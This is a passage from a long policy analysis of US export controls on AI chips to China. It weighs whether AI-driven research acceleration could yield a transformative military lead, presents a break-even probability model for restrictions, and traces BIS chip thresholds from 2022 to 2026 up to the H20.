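The best evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from inside a leading developer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks at about double the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, and it attributed most of the change to AI's help with the research. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

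Faster research is not yet an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one in less time. A simple model shows the difference. Suppose AI does all the research, let C stand for the total research done so far, and let the speed of new research be proportional to C raised to the power r:

speed of research = C^r

If r is above 1, each doubling of C takes less time than the one before, and progress keeps accelerating until something else stops it. If r is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, because good ideas are getting harder to find faster than AI is getting better at finding them. METR's estimate shows that AI contributes a lot to research that people still direct, but it cannot show whether r would be above or below 1 once AI did all the research.

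Sceptics think the value will be low, or that something other than ideas will limit progress. David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues count among the strongest replies, argues that research productivity tends to fall and that one slow step can hold up all the others. In AI that step might be experiments, which need chips and time however many clever researchers there are. Delaney replies that chip production and algorithms can both still improve by many orders of magnitude.

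Forecasts reflect this disagreement. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil estimated about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil is one of the more cautious participants, but even a 20 percent chance within about two years is high for something that could upset the military balance. If his median is right, though, armies will have more than a decade to adapt.

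### Does a small lead grow?

The capability gap between two countries can grow even if the leader's head start stays the same length. Suppose the two follow the same path six months apart, and AI capability, on some suitable measure, doubles every six months. The leader is then always twice as capable as its rival. If progress speeds up until capability doubles every three months, the same six-month lead makes the leader four times as capable, and if capability doubles every month, 64 times. The leader might also use its better systems to hinder the rival's research, which would lengthen the head start.

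The weak point is the assumption that the follower has to advance without help. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, points out that the gap between American and Chinese systems on performance tests fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months, and he concludes that advantages in AI disappear within months. Those figures, from 2025, compare released models, but this premise depends on the gap between the systems that do the research, which a company may keep to itself. Test scores also bunch together near the top of the scale, so a small gap in scores can hide a larger one in ability. Still, Bucy's task force saw the same pattern in jet engines and semiconductors, where followers gained from their own work and from the spread of everyone else's.

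Theft could close a gap faster than imitation. By copying a model's weights, a spy can gain months of progress in an afternoon, and Delaney thinks a country that could keep doing this might never fall far enough behind to be in danger. But he also says China might not be able to compete even with the same models, because it has less compute. With a tenth of the chips, for example, a country could use a stolen model to do only about a tenth of the research.

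This premise is conditional, because a lead grows if the leader guards its models and the follower is short of chips, and probably shrinks otherwise. Export controls influence this part of the argument most, so a government deciding whether to impose them cannot treat the size of a future lead as fixed.

### Does the lead become military power in time?

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the think tank RAND, uses "wonder weapon" for a sudden breakthrough that gives its first owner a large military advantage. This would be the quickest route to a decisive capability. One of the paper's examples is a system so good at finding and exploiting flaws in enemy networks that it could disable the enemy's ability to strike back in cyberspace. Such a weapon would not have to be manufactured, so a developer could have it on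 the day a model finished training, and the target might learn of it only when attacked. Mitre and Predd add that wonder weapons have been rare in history, and that how well an institution adopts a technology has usually mattered more than who discovered it.

In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Dafoe compare AI with electricity, a general-purpose technology that eventually changed nearly everything armies did. They argue that the military effects of such technologies are broad and delayed, and that many come indirectly, through a more productive economy. Armies were using the electric telegraph by the 1850s, but air-defence radar did not enter service until the late 1930s. In between, countries had to build power stations, train engineers and invent electrical equipment. Armed forces that could draw on a strong domestic electrical industry gained the most.

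AI could spread faster than electricity did, since software takes seconds to copy and armies already own the computers. But a commander still has to trust a system, train people to use it and buy whatever it controls. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon and the defence analyst Paul Scharre also have doubts, stressing that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

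If the slow view is right and military power comes from a country's whole AI industry after a delay of decades, keeping chips from the army's own laboratories will achieve little. A government would have to hold back the rival's civilian industry, which the army will later draw on, and accept the harm this causes. The benefit might arrive only after the rival had learned to make its own chips. If the wonder-weapon view is right, a short delay at the right moment could matter a great deal.

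Paul Triolo, a technology consultant who follows China, writes in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* that there is no evidence that an advanced generative model has given any military a new capability that would be decisive in a future conflict. He regards the supposed advantage from superintelligence as theoretical and five to ten years away. Claude's reported role in the Iran campaign is consistent with this view, because American forces were already far stronger than Iran's, and a staff with more analysts could have done the same work more slowly. By the definitions above, that role would be an incremental gain, perhaps a large one.

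His objection is a good answer to the claim that generative AI has already transformed war, but it is less effective against denying a rival AI capabilities as a precaution. Armed forces hide their best capabilities, and a government that waited for proof on a battlefield would have sold its rival the chips before that proof arrived.

### The cryptographic findings as a test case

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced a discovery closer to a wonder weapon. According to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, did not name the algorithms or publish the methods, and saw no immediate threat to the public. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption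 threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in current use.

Cryptography keeps orders secret and proves who sent them. A state that could secretly break its rival's military codes would know where the rival's forces were going, and if it could also forge messages, it might redirect them. Breaking codes on that scale would count as transformative. No public evidence shows that these weaknesses make that possible. According to Bloomingbit in December, the Financial Times reported that they do not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance.

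The episode supports part of the third premise. Models produced knowledge of possible military use without a factory or procurement programme, and before outsiders knew there was anything to prepare for. Mathematics of this kind can avoid most of the delay that Ding and Dafoe found with electricity.

It is much weaker evidence of a lasting lead. Two companies reached their results separately, so a third laboratory, perhaps a Chinese one, may not be far behind, and it now knows from the announcement that there is something to find. A defence also already exists, because the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. A few days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same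 change.

A rival can also switch, but this takes time. Satellites and weapons that have been in service for years may be hard to update, and a spy agency that has stored old encrypted messages can read them once a method becomes available. Based on public information, the findings could give their owner a serious intelligence advantage for as long as the other side's networks remain exposed. They would become transformative if they gave their owner access to the systems a rival's forces depend on before the rival could replace those systems.

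### Does nuclear deterrence cancel the lead?

China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so either would still risk retaliation even with a large lead in AI. Rendall and colleagues describe how AI might remove that risk. It could find submarines and mobile missile launchers so that a first strike would destroy them, or run a missile defence good enough to stop any surviving missiles. AI-assisted hackers might also get into the systems that carry launch orders.

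The main objection is that an attacker must be nearly perfect. Suppose it has to destroy 300 missiles and has a 99 percent chance with each, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, and on average three missiles survive. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need better than 99.96 percent reliability against each missile, in an operation it could never rehearse against the real target.

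Fearon argues in a 2025 RAND collection, which Rendall and colleagues discuss, that defenders could defeat these methods with countermeasures that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome. Delaney considers an attack in which tiny drones jam missile launchers with small explosions. He expects it would miss some launchers, possibly leaving dozens of warheads to launch in reply. States can also keep their nuclear command networks physically separate from other networks.

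However, the calculation assumes that each missile is a separate problem, which would be false if all of them shared a flaw. If every launch order passed through one vulnerable piece of software, a single attack could stop 300 missiles as easily as one. This is the most worrying route to a disarming strike, and a nuclear state can reduce the danger by sending the order through several differently designed systems.

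Some writers reject attempts to judge whether an AI capability would be decisive. Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compare a superintelligence with a god. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people guessing whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They may be right, and a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. But the comparison would apply equally to any defence against any danger, so it doesn't help an official decide which chips to withhold.

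This premise looks the weakest of the four for the next several years. RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, found that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries think it can do as on what it can actually do. A state frightened by a rival's AI projects might attack or sabotage them first, even if its fears are mistaken.

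Nuclear weapons also offer only limited protection. They make it very dangerous to invade China or overthrow its government, but they did not stop nuclear powers from losing conventional wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan. An American or Chinese lead in AI could determine who wins a naval battle near Taiwan even if both sides kept their nuclear weapons. Such a lead would be transformative even if it were not decisive, and preventing it is a more plausible reason for strict controls than preventing world domination.

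### Signs that a capability is transformative

Bucy's task force gave officials a definition but no way to tell when a technology met it. The following checkable signs would help, but no single one is enough, since an army may reorganise for bad reasons and a fast-moving technology may have little military use.

| Sign | What would count as evidence | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
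| AI research feeds on itself | Successive doublings of research output take less and less time, with people doing less of the work | METR estimates one doubling of pace at Anthropic; no established series |
| The lead lasts | The follower still needs as many months to match a new system, even as progress speeds up | Unclear; test scores narrowed up to 2025 |
| Forces can do something new | A unit performs a task that more people and older equipment could not | No public case from generative AI |
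| Disclosure does not end the advantage | The capability still works after the rival learns of it and tries to respond | Doubtful for the cryptographic findings, because replacement standards exist |
| Use follows discovery quickly | Forces use a new capability within months, at scale | Some intelligence and targeting work; little evidence for weapons |
| The other side rebuilds | A rival scraps, hides or redesigns a whole class of forces or systems | Faster replacement of cryptography in the most sensitive US networks |

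The most convincing signs that an AI capability is transformative or decisive appear last. By the time a navy redesigns its submarine fleet because AI can find the submarines, a decision about chips would come years too late. Faster research and a lasting lead would appear much earlier. They bear most directly on how much compute a rival should have, but they are weak evidence of how its military would use that compute.

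These signs are also hard to see from outside. METR could measure the change at Anthropic only because the company gave it access, and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. A government that wants to base its controls on these signs would need similar regular access to its own country's laboratories, and some idea of what is happening in the rival's.

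## How uncertainty and stakes set the tolerance for risk

A government that cannot yet tell whether a capability is transformative can still work out how likely this would have to be for a restriction to justify the harm it would cause. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology and national security policy in Biden's White House and later became Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the principle informally in a September 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He said officials had to accept some "collateral impact" when they kept dual-use technology from China, and that the amount should depend on the advantage they expected the technology to give: "If you think they could be transformative, then you take more risk".

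He meant the risk of damaging ordinary trade over something that turns out to be harmless. Risk tolerance concerns the opposite danger. It is the largest chance the government will accept of the rival gaining a transformative capability, in order to avoid the costs of a restriction. On Chhabra's principle, this tolerance should fall as the stakes rise.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a government is deciding whether to restrict one technology. The decision depends on five quantities:

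- *p*, the chance that the capability is transformative
- *V*, the loss if the rival obtains it and it is transformative
- *v*, the loss if the rival obtains it and it is not
- *r*, the share of the loss that the restriction averts
- *K*, the full cost of the restriction, including lost sales, harm to civilians, quarrels with allies and enforcement

Without a restriction, the expected loss is pV + (1 − p)v. The government should deny the technology when the part of this loss that it can avert is larger than the cost:

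r[pV + (1 − p)v] > K

Solving for p gives the break-even chance:

p* = (K/r − v) / (V − v)

If K = 10, r = 0.3 and v = 5, with every loss and cost in the same unit, then p* is 28.3/95, or about 30 percent, when V is 100, and 28.3/995, or about 3 percent, when V is 1,000. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured V for any AI capability, but they show that when the possible loss is ten times as large, the government should tolerate only about a tenth of the chance.

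The same formula gives the most a government should pay for a restriction. At a 20 percent chance, a restriction is worth up to 7.2 if V is 100 and up to 61.2 if V is 1,000. If the capability is certain to be ordinary, the restriction averts a loss of only 1.5, so paying 10 for it wastes money.

A leaky restriction is much harder to justify. Halving r raises the break-even chance as much as doubling K does, because K and r enter the formula only as the ratio K/r. If smuggling cut r from 0.3 to 0.1, a restriction with V at 100 would break even only if the capability were certain to be transformative.

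K also changes with the market. *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* (Smith and Burack, 2025) points out that Nvidia's chips were sold out, so American companies would have bought the chips that China could not buy. During such a shortage, lost sales add little to K.

The formula's most doubtful simplification is that r is the same for ordinary and transformative losses. A rival short of chips would probably reserve them for the projects it valued most, so shops and start-ups would go without first. Suppose the restriction averted 30 percent of an ordinary loss but only 5 percent of a transformative one. With V at 1,000, the break-even chance would then be about 18 percent instead of 3 percent. The restriction could also avert a larger share of the transformative loss than of the ordinary one, because training a frontier model takes so many chips that a shortage might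 prevent it while leaving smaller military projects untouched.

### Selling by mistake and denying by mistake

A government can err by selling something that proves transformative or by denying something that proves ordinary. This table gives the total loss from each choice when V is 100, including the cost of the restriction.

| Choice | Loss if the capability is ordinary | Loss if it is transformative |
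|---|---|---|
| Sell | 5 | 100 |
| Deny | 13.5 | 80 |

A mistaken denial leaves the government 8.5 worse off than a sale would have, and a mistaken sale leaves it 20 worse off than a denial would have. If V is 1,000, the loss from a mistaken sale rises to 290, while the loss from a mistaken denial stays at 8.5. High stakes therefore justify a policy that is usually wrong. With V at 1,000, the government should deny a technology that has a 5 percent chance of being harmful, even though 19 in 20 such denials will be mistakes.

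The comparison also depends on how easily the government can undo each mistake. If it refuses a licence today, it can grant it next year, but it cannot take back a chip that has reached China. It can still stop later shipments, and the chips already delivered will be slow compared with new ones in a few years. The 2026 licensing policy for the H200 also limits the damage from a mistake by capping exports to China at half of what US customers buy, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026).

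The models a buyer trains on the chips can outlast the chips themselves. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the effects of publishing weights, notes that chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained, and nobody can recall weights once they are published.

Denial also has permanent effects. According to Just Security, US controls have already made the Chinese AI industry less willing to treat American firms as trusted suppliers. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* adds that a temporary pause in the controls would not change Beijing's expectations, so Beijing would keep subsidising domestic chips. The US may therefore not recover the market by lifting a restriction. But much of this damage has already happened, and K should include only the further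 damage from a new restriction.

If a mistaken sale is harder to undo, a government has a reason to wait for better evidence. Suppose V is 100 and p is 20 percent. A government that had to choose once and for all should sell, because 20 percent is below the break-even chance. Now suppose it can deny the technology for one year at a cost of 2, and will then know whether the capability is transformative. If it is, the government keeps the restriction, which averts a loss of 30 for a total cost of 10. If it is not, the government lifts the restriction and has lost about 2. The expected gain is:

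0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 2 = 2.4

A temporary denial is then worthwhile even though a permanent one is not. The gain would disappear if a year of denial did lasting damage worth 5, for example by persuading Chinese buyers to switch suppliers for good. The gain also depends on officials lifting restrictions that prove unnecessary, which they often seem not to do, judging by the 700 pages of the Militarily Critical Technologies List.

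### Choosing without reliable odds

The expected-value rule needs a figure for p, and well-informed people disagree widely about it. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes two rules that don't need one. Under *maximin*, a decision-maker picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under *minimax regret*, the decision-maker works out how far each option could fall short of the best choice in the same circumstances, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

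In the table, both rules favour denial. Its worst result is a loss of 80, compared with 100 for selling, and its largest regret is 8.5, compared with 20. A government that maximised expected value would deny only if it put the chance above 30 percent.

The two rules give different answers if the restriction causes a loss of 20 instead of 10. Denial then leads to a loss of 90 at worst, so the government still denies under maximin. But a mistaken denial loses 18.5 more than selling would have, and a mistaken sale loses 10 more than denial would have, so the government sells under minimax regret.

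With only two options and two possible outcomes, each rule amounts to picking a value for p. A government following maximin denies whenever rV > K, as if it were certain that the capability was transformative. One following minimax regret denies whenever r(V + v)/2 > K, as if p were one half. A government that adopts either rule because it distrusts estimates of p therefore still acts on an estimate that nobody has defended.

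Maximin can also lead to pointless restrictions. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), which deals with infrastructure investment, calls the equivalent rule for costs an extreme form of risk aversion, because a planner will choose whatever is least bad in the disaster scenario even if the choice makes almost no difference there. If V is 1,000 and a restriction costing 10 averts 1.1 percent of the loss, the government would lose 999 with the restriction and 1,000 without it. Under maximin it would impose the restriction to save that 1, although doing so would leave it almost 10 worse off if the capability turned out to be ordinary.

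Precaution, a looser idea than either rule, holds that a government should act before it has proof when a harm could be severe and permanent. This is reasonable advice about when to act, but it doesn't settle how much to spend. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman (2026) offer a more practical version. They advise officials to start with the future they think most likely and test each policy against it. Officials should then look for ways to avoid or soften the worst outcomes, even those they consider unlikely, and favour policies that work in several futures or that they can reverse.

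Sullivan and Feldman describe eight possible futures based on three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. The answers affect r as well as p. If superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, they would tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability". If copying is easy because China has a good alternative to American chips, they consider chip controls essentially useless, even if superintelligence is possible. If copying is easy because China can steal models or imitate their outputs, the controls can still delay it. A high chance of a transformative capability is therefore not enough to justify a chip control, because the control also has to work in the future where that capability appears.

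### When the capability arrives

A restriction can hold a rival back for some years and then help it. Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips buy Chinese ones, which gives Chinese chipmakers money and experience. China might eventually have more compute than if it had kept importing, and the United States would have lost its power to cut off the supply.

To include this, let r be 0.3 during an early period and −0.1 afterwards. Call the chance that a transformative capability arrives in the early period *e* and the chance that it arrives later *l*. Leaving aside the small loss from ordinary capabilities, the restriction averts:

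(0.3e − 0.1l)V

Even without counting its costs, the restriction does more good than harm only if the chance that the capability arrives early (e) is more than a third of the chance that it arrives late (l). If the capability is certain to arrive at some point, e has to be above 25 percent.

The United States made a bet of this kind in October 2022, some weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when it imposed broad export controls on advanced chips. The case for them depended on a forecast about AI. Brookings cites the historian Chris Miller's view that the real cause was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Chhabra recalls that people more easily understood that the chips went into computers for modelling nuclear weapons. He says the chips were used this way, but not on a scale that export controls would really affect.

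In 2025, Chhabra still thought the forecast was right. He expected transformative capabilities within three years, and put the odds at "60% or 70%" even after what he called a healthy discount. He concluded that the United States should not let the race become close while it still had the advantage in hardware. If the chance of early arrival is 65 percent and the chance of later arrival is 35 percent, the restriction in the example averts 16 percent of V, which exceeds its cost of 10 even if V is only 100.

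Brookings argued the opposite in February 2026. It said that progress from making models larger seemed to have stalled, that leading models had become hard to tell apart, and that future gains would come from useful applications. On that view, strict controls would shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese chips replace theirs. Brookings gave no probabilities, but someone who put the chance of early arrival at 10 percent and later arrival at 50 percent would calculate the restriction's benefit as −2 percent of V, making it harmful even if it cost nothing.

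The two sides agree on more than they seem to. Brookings accepted that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence had been close and had required chips only the United States could supply, and Chhabra's case depends on the window being short. They disagree mostly about e.

Two developments since February are hard to reconcile with a plateau in AI progress, which was Brookings' main reason for thinking that superintelligence is far away. METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, and unreleased models have discovered cryptographic weaknesses. This evidence does not establish Chhabra's odds. Better models still have to be turned into military power, which could take much longer than three years if Ding and Dafoe's comparison with electricity is right.

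Chhabra also works for a company that competes with the Chinese developers the controls restrict. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom the International Center for Law & Economics quotes, says that heads of AI companies have been saying for a while that powerful AI is two years away, and that they have their own incentives. Lambert takes their forecasts seriously but adds a few years, which puts powerful AI at around 2030 or a little later.

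Adding a few years matters less if the early period is long. Ege Erdil has forecast a 20 percent chance before 2029 and a median date of 2040. These forecasts concern slightly different milestones, but this example assumes that both describe the arrival of a transformative capability that is certain to come eventually. If Chinese chips catch up by 2029, the capability has a 20 percent chance of arriving early and an 80 percent chance of arriving later, and the restriction adds 2 percent of V to the expected loss. If they do not catch up until 2040, the chances are even, and the restriction averts 10 percent of V. The forecast for AI is the same in both cases, so a government also needs a forecast for Chinese chipmaking.

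Supporters of controls doubt that r ever becomes negative. Smith and Burack say that China has spent more than $150 billion on its chip industry since 2014, years before the controls, and that in 2020 Xi Jinping called for replacing foreign technology. Chhabra sees almost no chance that selling China more chips would stop this effort, because in one industry after another China has bought foreign technology until it could make its own. If China would have developed the same chips on the same schedule without the controls, r would later fall to zero but not below it, and any real chance of early arrival would count in favour of denial.

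This is convincing about Beijing's intentions but less so about Chinese companies. Smith and Burack themselves say those companies are desperate for Nvidia's chips and prefer them to domestic ones. A ban turns these reluctant companies into Huawei customers, which subsidies alone might take much longer to do. Denial therefore seems likely to cause some later harm, though how much is uncertain.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson, as summarized by the International Center for Law & Economics, proposes lengthening the early period directly by tightening controls on chipmaking equipment and dropping those on finished chips. China would then have less reason to develop its own chips and more difficulty making them, but it would have more compute in the meantime. That trade is sensible for someone who expects transformative AI in the late 2030s but poor for someone who expects it in 2028.

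A capability could also arrive too soon for a restriction to matter. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that if transformative AI is close, it is already too late for chip policy to matter, and that if it is far off, countries will win by getting more benefit from AI rather than by controlling chip production. A ban on new sales cannot stop a laboratory from training a model on chips it already has. But running AI widely also takes chips, and after an exchange with a commenter, the essay's author accepted that chip export controls would probably matter.

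### Bold action in a narrow form

CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), by Jacob Stokes and Alexander Sullivan with Noah Greene, recommends "bold action" to constrain China's progress in AI for military and repressive purposes, in "a narrow way that avoids self-defeating steps". This advice to keep controls narrow might seem to conflict with accepting more collateral harm when the stakes are higher.

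In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, testimony to a congressional commission partly adapted from earlier work, Stokes (2024) explains why controls should be narrow. Most AI innovation comes from companies, so controls have to take account of markets and of how the technology works, and the United States has to coordinate them with its allies. Stokes expects most changes from AI to be incremental and narrow in the near and medium term, while some later ones could be "revolutionary and general". He supports the chip controls as smart actions that will need updating. Unlike Chhabra, he does not say that officials should accept more collateral harm when they expect a larger military gain.

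The formula helps show when a narrower restriction is better even though it averts less of the loss. The broad restriction from the earlier examples averts 30 percent of the loss at a cost of 10. A narrow one that averts half as much, 15 percent, has a quarter of the cost, 2.5. This table gives the expected net gain from each when p is 20 percent.

| Restriction | Net gain if V is 100 | Net gain if V is 1,000 |
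|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1.1 | 28.1 |
| Broad | −2.8 | 51.2 |

If V is 100, only the narrow restriction is worth having. If V is 1,000, both are, but the broad one is better because the extra loss it averts is greater than its extra cost. On these numbers, the government should switch from narrow to broad once the expected loss passes 50, which takes a 47 percent chance if V is 100 and less than 5 percent if V is 1,000.

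CNAS's advice therefore suits a period in which AI makes armies somewhat better, and Chhabra's suits one in which AI may transform them. Even in the second case, a government should not cause damage that prevents nothing. Chhabra's principle permits collateral harm only in exchange for a larger r, so it does not support a rule that bankrupts an ordinary Chinese retailer while the PLA still gets its chips from a smuggler.

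### Tiny chances of vast losses

The formula seems to justify almost anything if the possible loss is large enough. With V at one million and the other values unchanged, the break-even chance falls to about 1 in 35,000. An official could imagine a route from nearly any product to Chinese military dominance, give it a 1 in 10,000 chance, and demand a ban. Making r small only partly solves the problem, because the official can make V even larger.

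A better reply is that restrictions can also cause vast losses. The International Center for Law & Economics describes how this could happen over Taiwan, whose chipmaker TSMC supplies both China and the United States. If China could still buy TSMC's best chips, a war that destroyed the factories would hurt China badly. Once controls have cut China off, it has less to lose from such a war, while the United States still depends on the factories. If a restriction raised the chance of a war with losses of 1,000 by one percentage point, K would double from 10 to 20. With V at 1,000, the break-even chance would then rise from about 3 percent to about 6 percent.

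At odds of 1 in 35,000, nobody can say whether a restriction makes disaster more or less likely. It might stop a dangerous Chinese project, or it might drive the project into secrecy and damage the relations that would have helped to contain an accident. An official who counts the tiny chances on only one side will always reach that side's conclusion. A small chance of disaster can justify a restriction only if there is some evidence that the restriction would reduce the danger on balance, such as a plausible route from the product to the military capability and a reason to think the rival could not get the product elsewhere.

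Governments also have limited enforcement staff and limited goodwill from allies. A restriction that looks only slightly worthwhile may take both away from a more important one. During the Cold War, for example, customs officers spent time chasing personal computers instead of enforcing more important restrictions. Some dangers also have cheaper remedies. Replacing vulnerable cryptography protects American networks against every attacker, whatever chips China can buy.

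These replies are enough to reject maximin and the strictest forms of precaution, which consider only how bad the worst outcome would be. They do not defeat the case for the chip controls, because its supporters do not rely on tiny chances. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, asked Chhabra how much single-digit or low double-digit odds of radical change had influenced policy under Biden, and Chhabra's estimate was far higher. With V at 1,000, even a 10 percent chance is more than three times the break-even level.

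V is still the least certain number in the calculation. Changing it from 100 to 1,000 changes the tolerable chance tenfold, and no experiment can show which figure is closer to the truth. An official who wants a restriction can therefore pick a high V, and a chipmaker that wants sales can pick a low one. This is harder to do if both have to say in advance what evidence would change the decision, such as a year when the American lead shrank despite the controls, or a Chinese chip that matched the restricted one.

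## How large a lead to keep: chip thresholds from 2022 to 2026

A government that restricts chips has to say which ones, and the answer depends on how far behind it wants its rival to be. American officials have pursued three different aims:

- *The largest possible lead.* The government fixes a limit and leaves it there while its own chips improve, so the gap keeps growing.
- *A sliding scale.* The government lets the rival buy chips a fixed distance behind the best and raises the limit as the best improves.
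- *A lag that keeps the rival buying.* The government allows sales of chips somewhat better than the rival can make, so that the rival's companies have little reason to switch to domestic ones.

These aims soon lead to very different limits, because chips improve quickly. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a limit fixed at the speed of today's best chip would be a quarter of the best chip's speed in about three years and a sixteenth in about six. A sliding scale with a three-year lag would instead always allow the rival chips about a quarter as fast as the best at the time.

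The limit for the third aim depends on how fast the rival's own chips improve. If Chinese chips improved faster than American ones, the United States would have to sell chips closer and closer to its best to keep its Chinese customers, and might eventually have to sell the best one. If Chinese chips stagnated, it could keep those customers while selling them much weaker chips than a sliding scale would allow.

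### Sullivan's speech

Until 2022 the United States followed something like a sliding scale. On 16 September of that year, Jake Sullivan said at a Washington think tank that staying "a couple of generations ahead" of China in technologies such as semiconductors was no longer enough. "We must maintain as large of a lead as possible," he said, according to The Wire China. This new aim set no limit on the lead. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about every two years, so at the rate of improvement Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a two-generation lag would leave China with chips about a seventh as fast as the best.

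Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, so the speech announced a decision he had already made. Officials hurried to get the rule in force before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H100 chip, which was about to enter full production.

Sullivan also promised a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. Triolo considers this somewhat contradictory, because officials also described chips, AI, biotechnology and green technology as major security concerns. But a government can seek the largest possible lead in a few fields and leave the rest alone. A bigger difficulty is that officials cannot work out where to set a limit from Sullivan's aim alone. Taken literally, it would rule out selling China any chip useful for AI. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at BIS under Biden, told The Wire China that drawing the line was "a fraught process" and that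 officials had to keep updating it.

### The October 2022 limit

BIS set the limit at a total processing performance of 4,800. Nvidia's A100, its leading chip before the H100, carries out 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which puts it just over the line:

312 × 16 = 4,992

BIS counts multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total as two operations. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, BIS uses its highest score. Chips usually run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so the score is often about the same at 8 bits as at 16.

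A chip needed a licence only if it also failed a second test, of the speed of its links to other chips. Chips training a model together constantly exchange results, and they spend much of their time waiting if the links are slow. BIS set this limit at 600 gigabytes a second, the speed of the A100's links. Both limits seem to have been chosen to catch the A100.

The rule restricted only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could comply by slowing the links. It sold China the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with links of 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was legal even though its processing performance was more than three times the limit. The rule therefore fell well short of keeping the largest possible lead, because for about a year Chinese companies could buy chips that did arithmetic as fast as the best in the United States.

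The slower links did put Chinese companies at a disadvantage. *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen 2025), a former Pentagon AI official's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, cites an interview in which the head of DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng, said that US restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. Allen takes this to be the penalty for training on H800s. If so, an H800 was as useful for training as a chip with fast links and a score of about 4,000 to 8,000, a range that includes the A100. But DeepSeek also reduced the penalty by reorganising its training so that the chips exchanged less data. How well the link limit worked therefore depended partly on the skill of Chinese engineers, which BIS could not control.

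### Why the 2023 rule measured density

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test. Any data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more now needed a licence regardless of its link speed, which stopped sales of the A800 and H800.

A limit on processing performance alone would have left another way around the rule. The H100 scores 15,824 and has an area of 814 square millimetres. If Nvidia had cut the design into quarters, each piece would have scored 3,956, and a Chinese buyer could have bought four of them and connected them. BIS therefore added a measure called performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres:

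15,824 / 814 = 19.4

Each quarter would have the same density as the whole chip. Under the new rule, a chip needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92 and its score was at least 1,600.

BIS also created a band just below these limits. It covered chips that scored from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and chips that scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could ship these chips without a full licence application if they notified BIS first. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule exempted chips for consumer products but required notification for a few high-end gaming chips.

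Nvidia again designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fit the rule. The H20 had the same area as the H100, but much of its arithmetic circuitry was disabled. It scored 2,368, with a density of 2.9, which put it just outside even the notification band.

| Chip | 16-bit speed × bit length | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 |
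| H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H100 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H200 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 900 | 4,800 |

### Why memory came to matter

The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's processing score but reads from memory faster. This makes it poor for training large models but good for running them.

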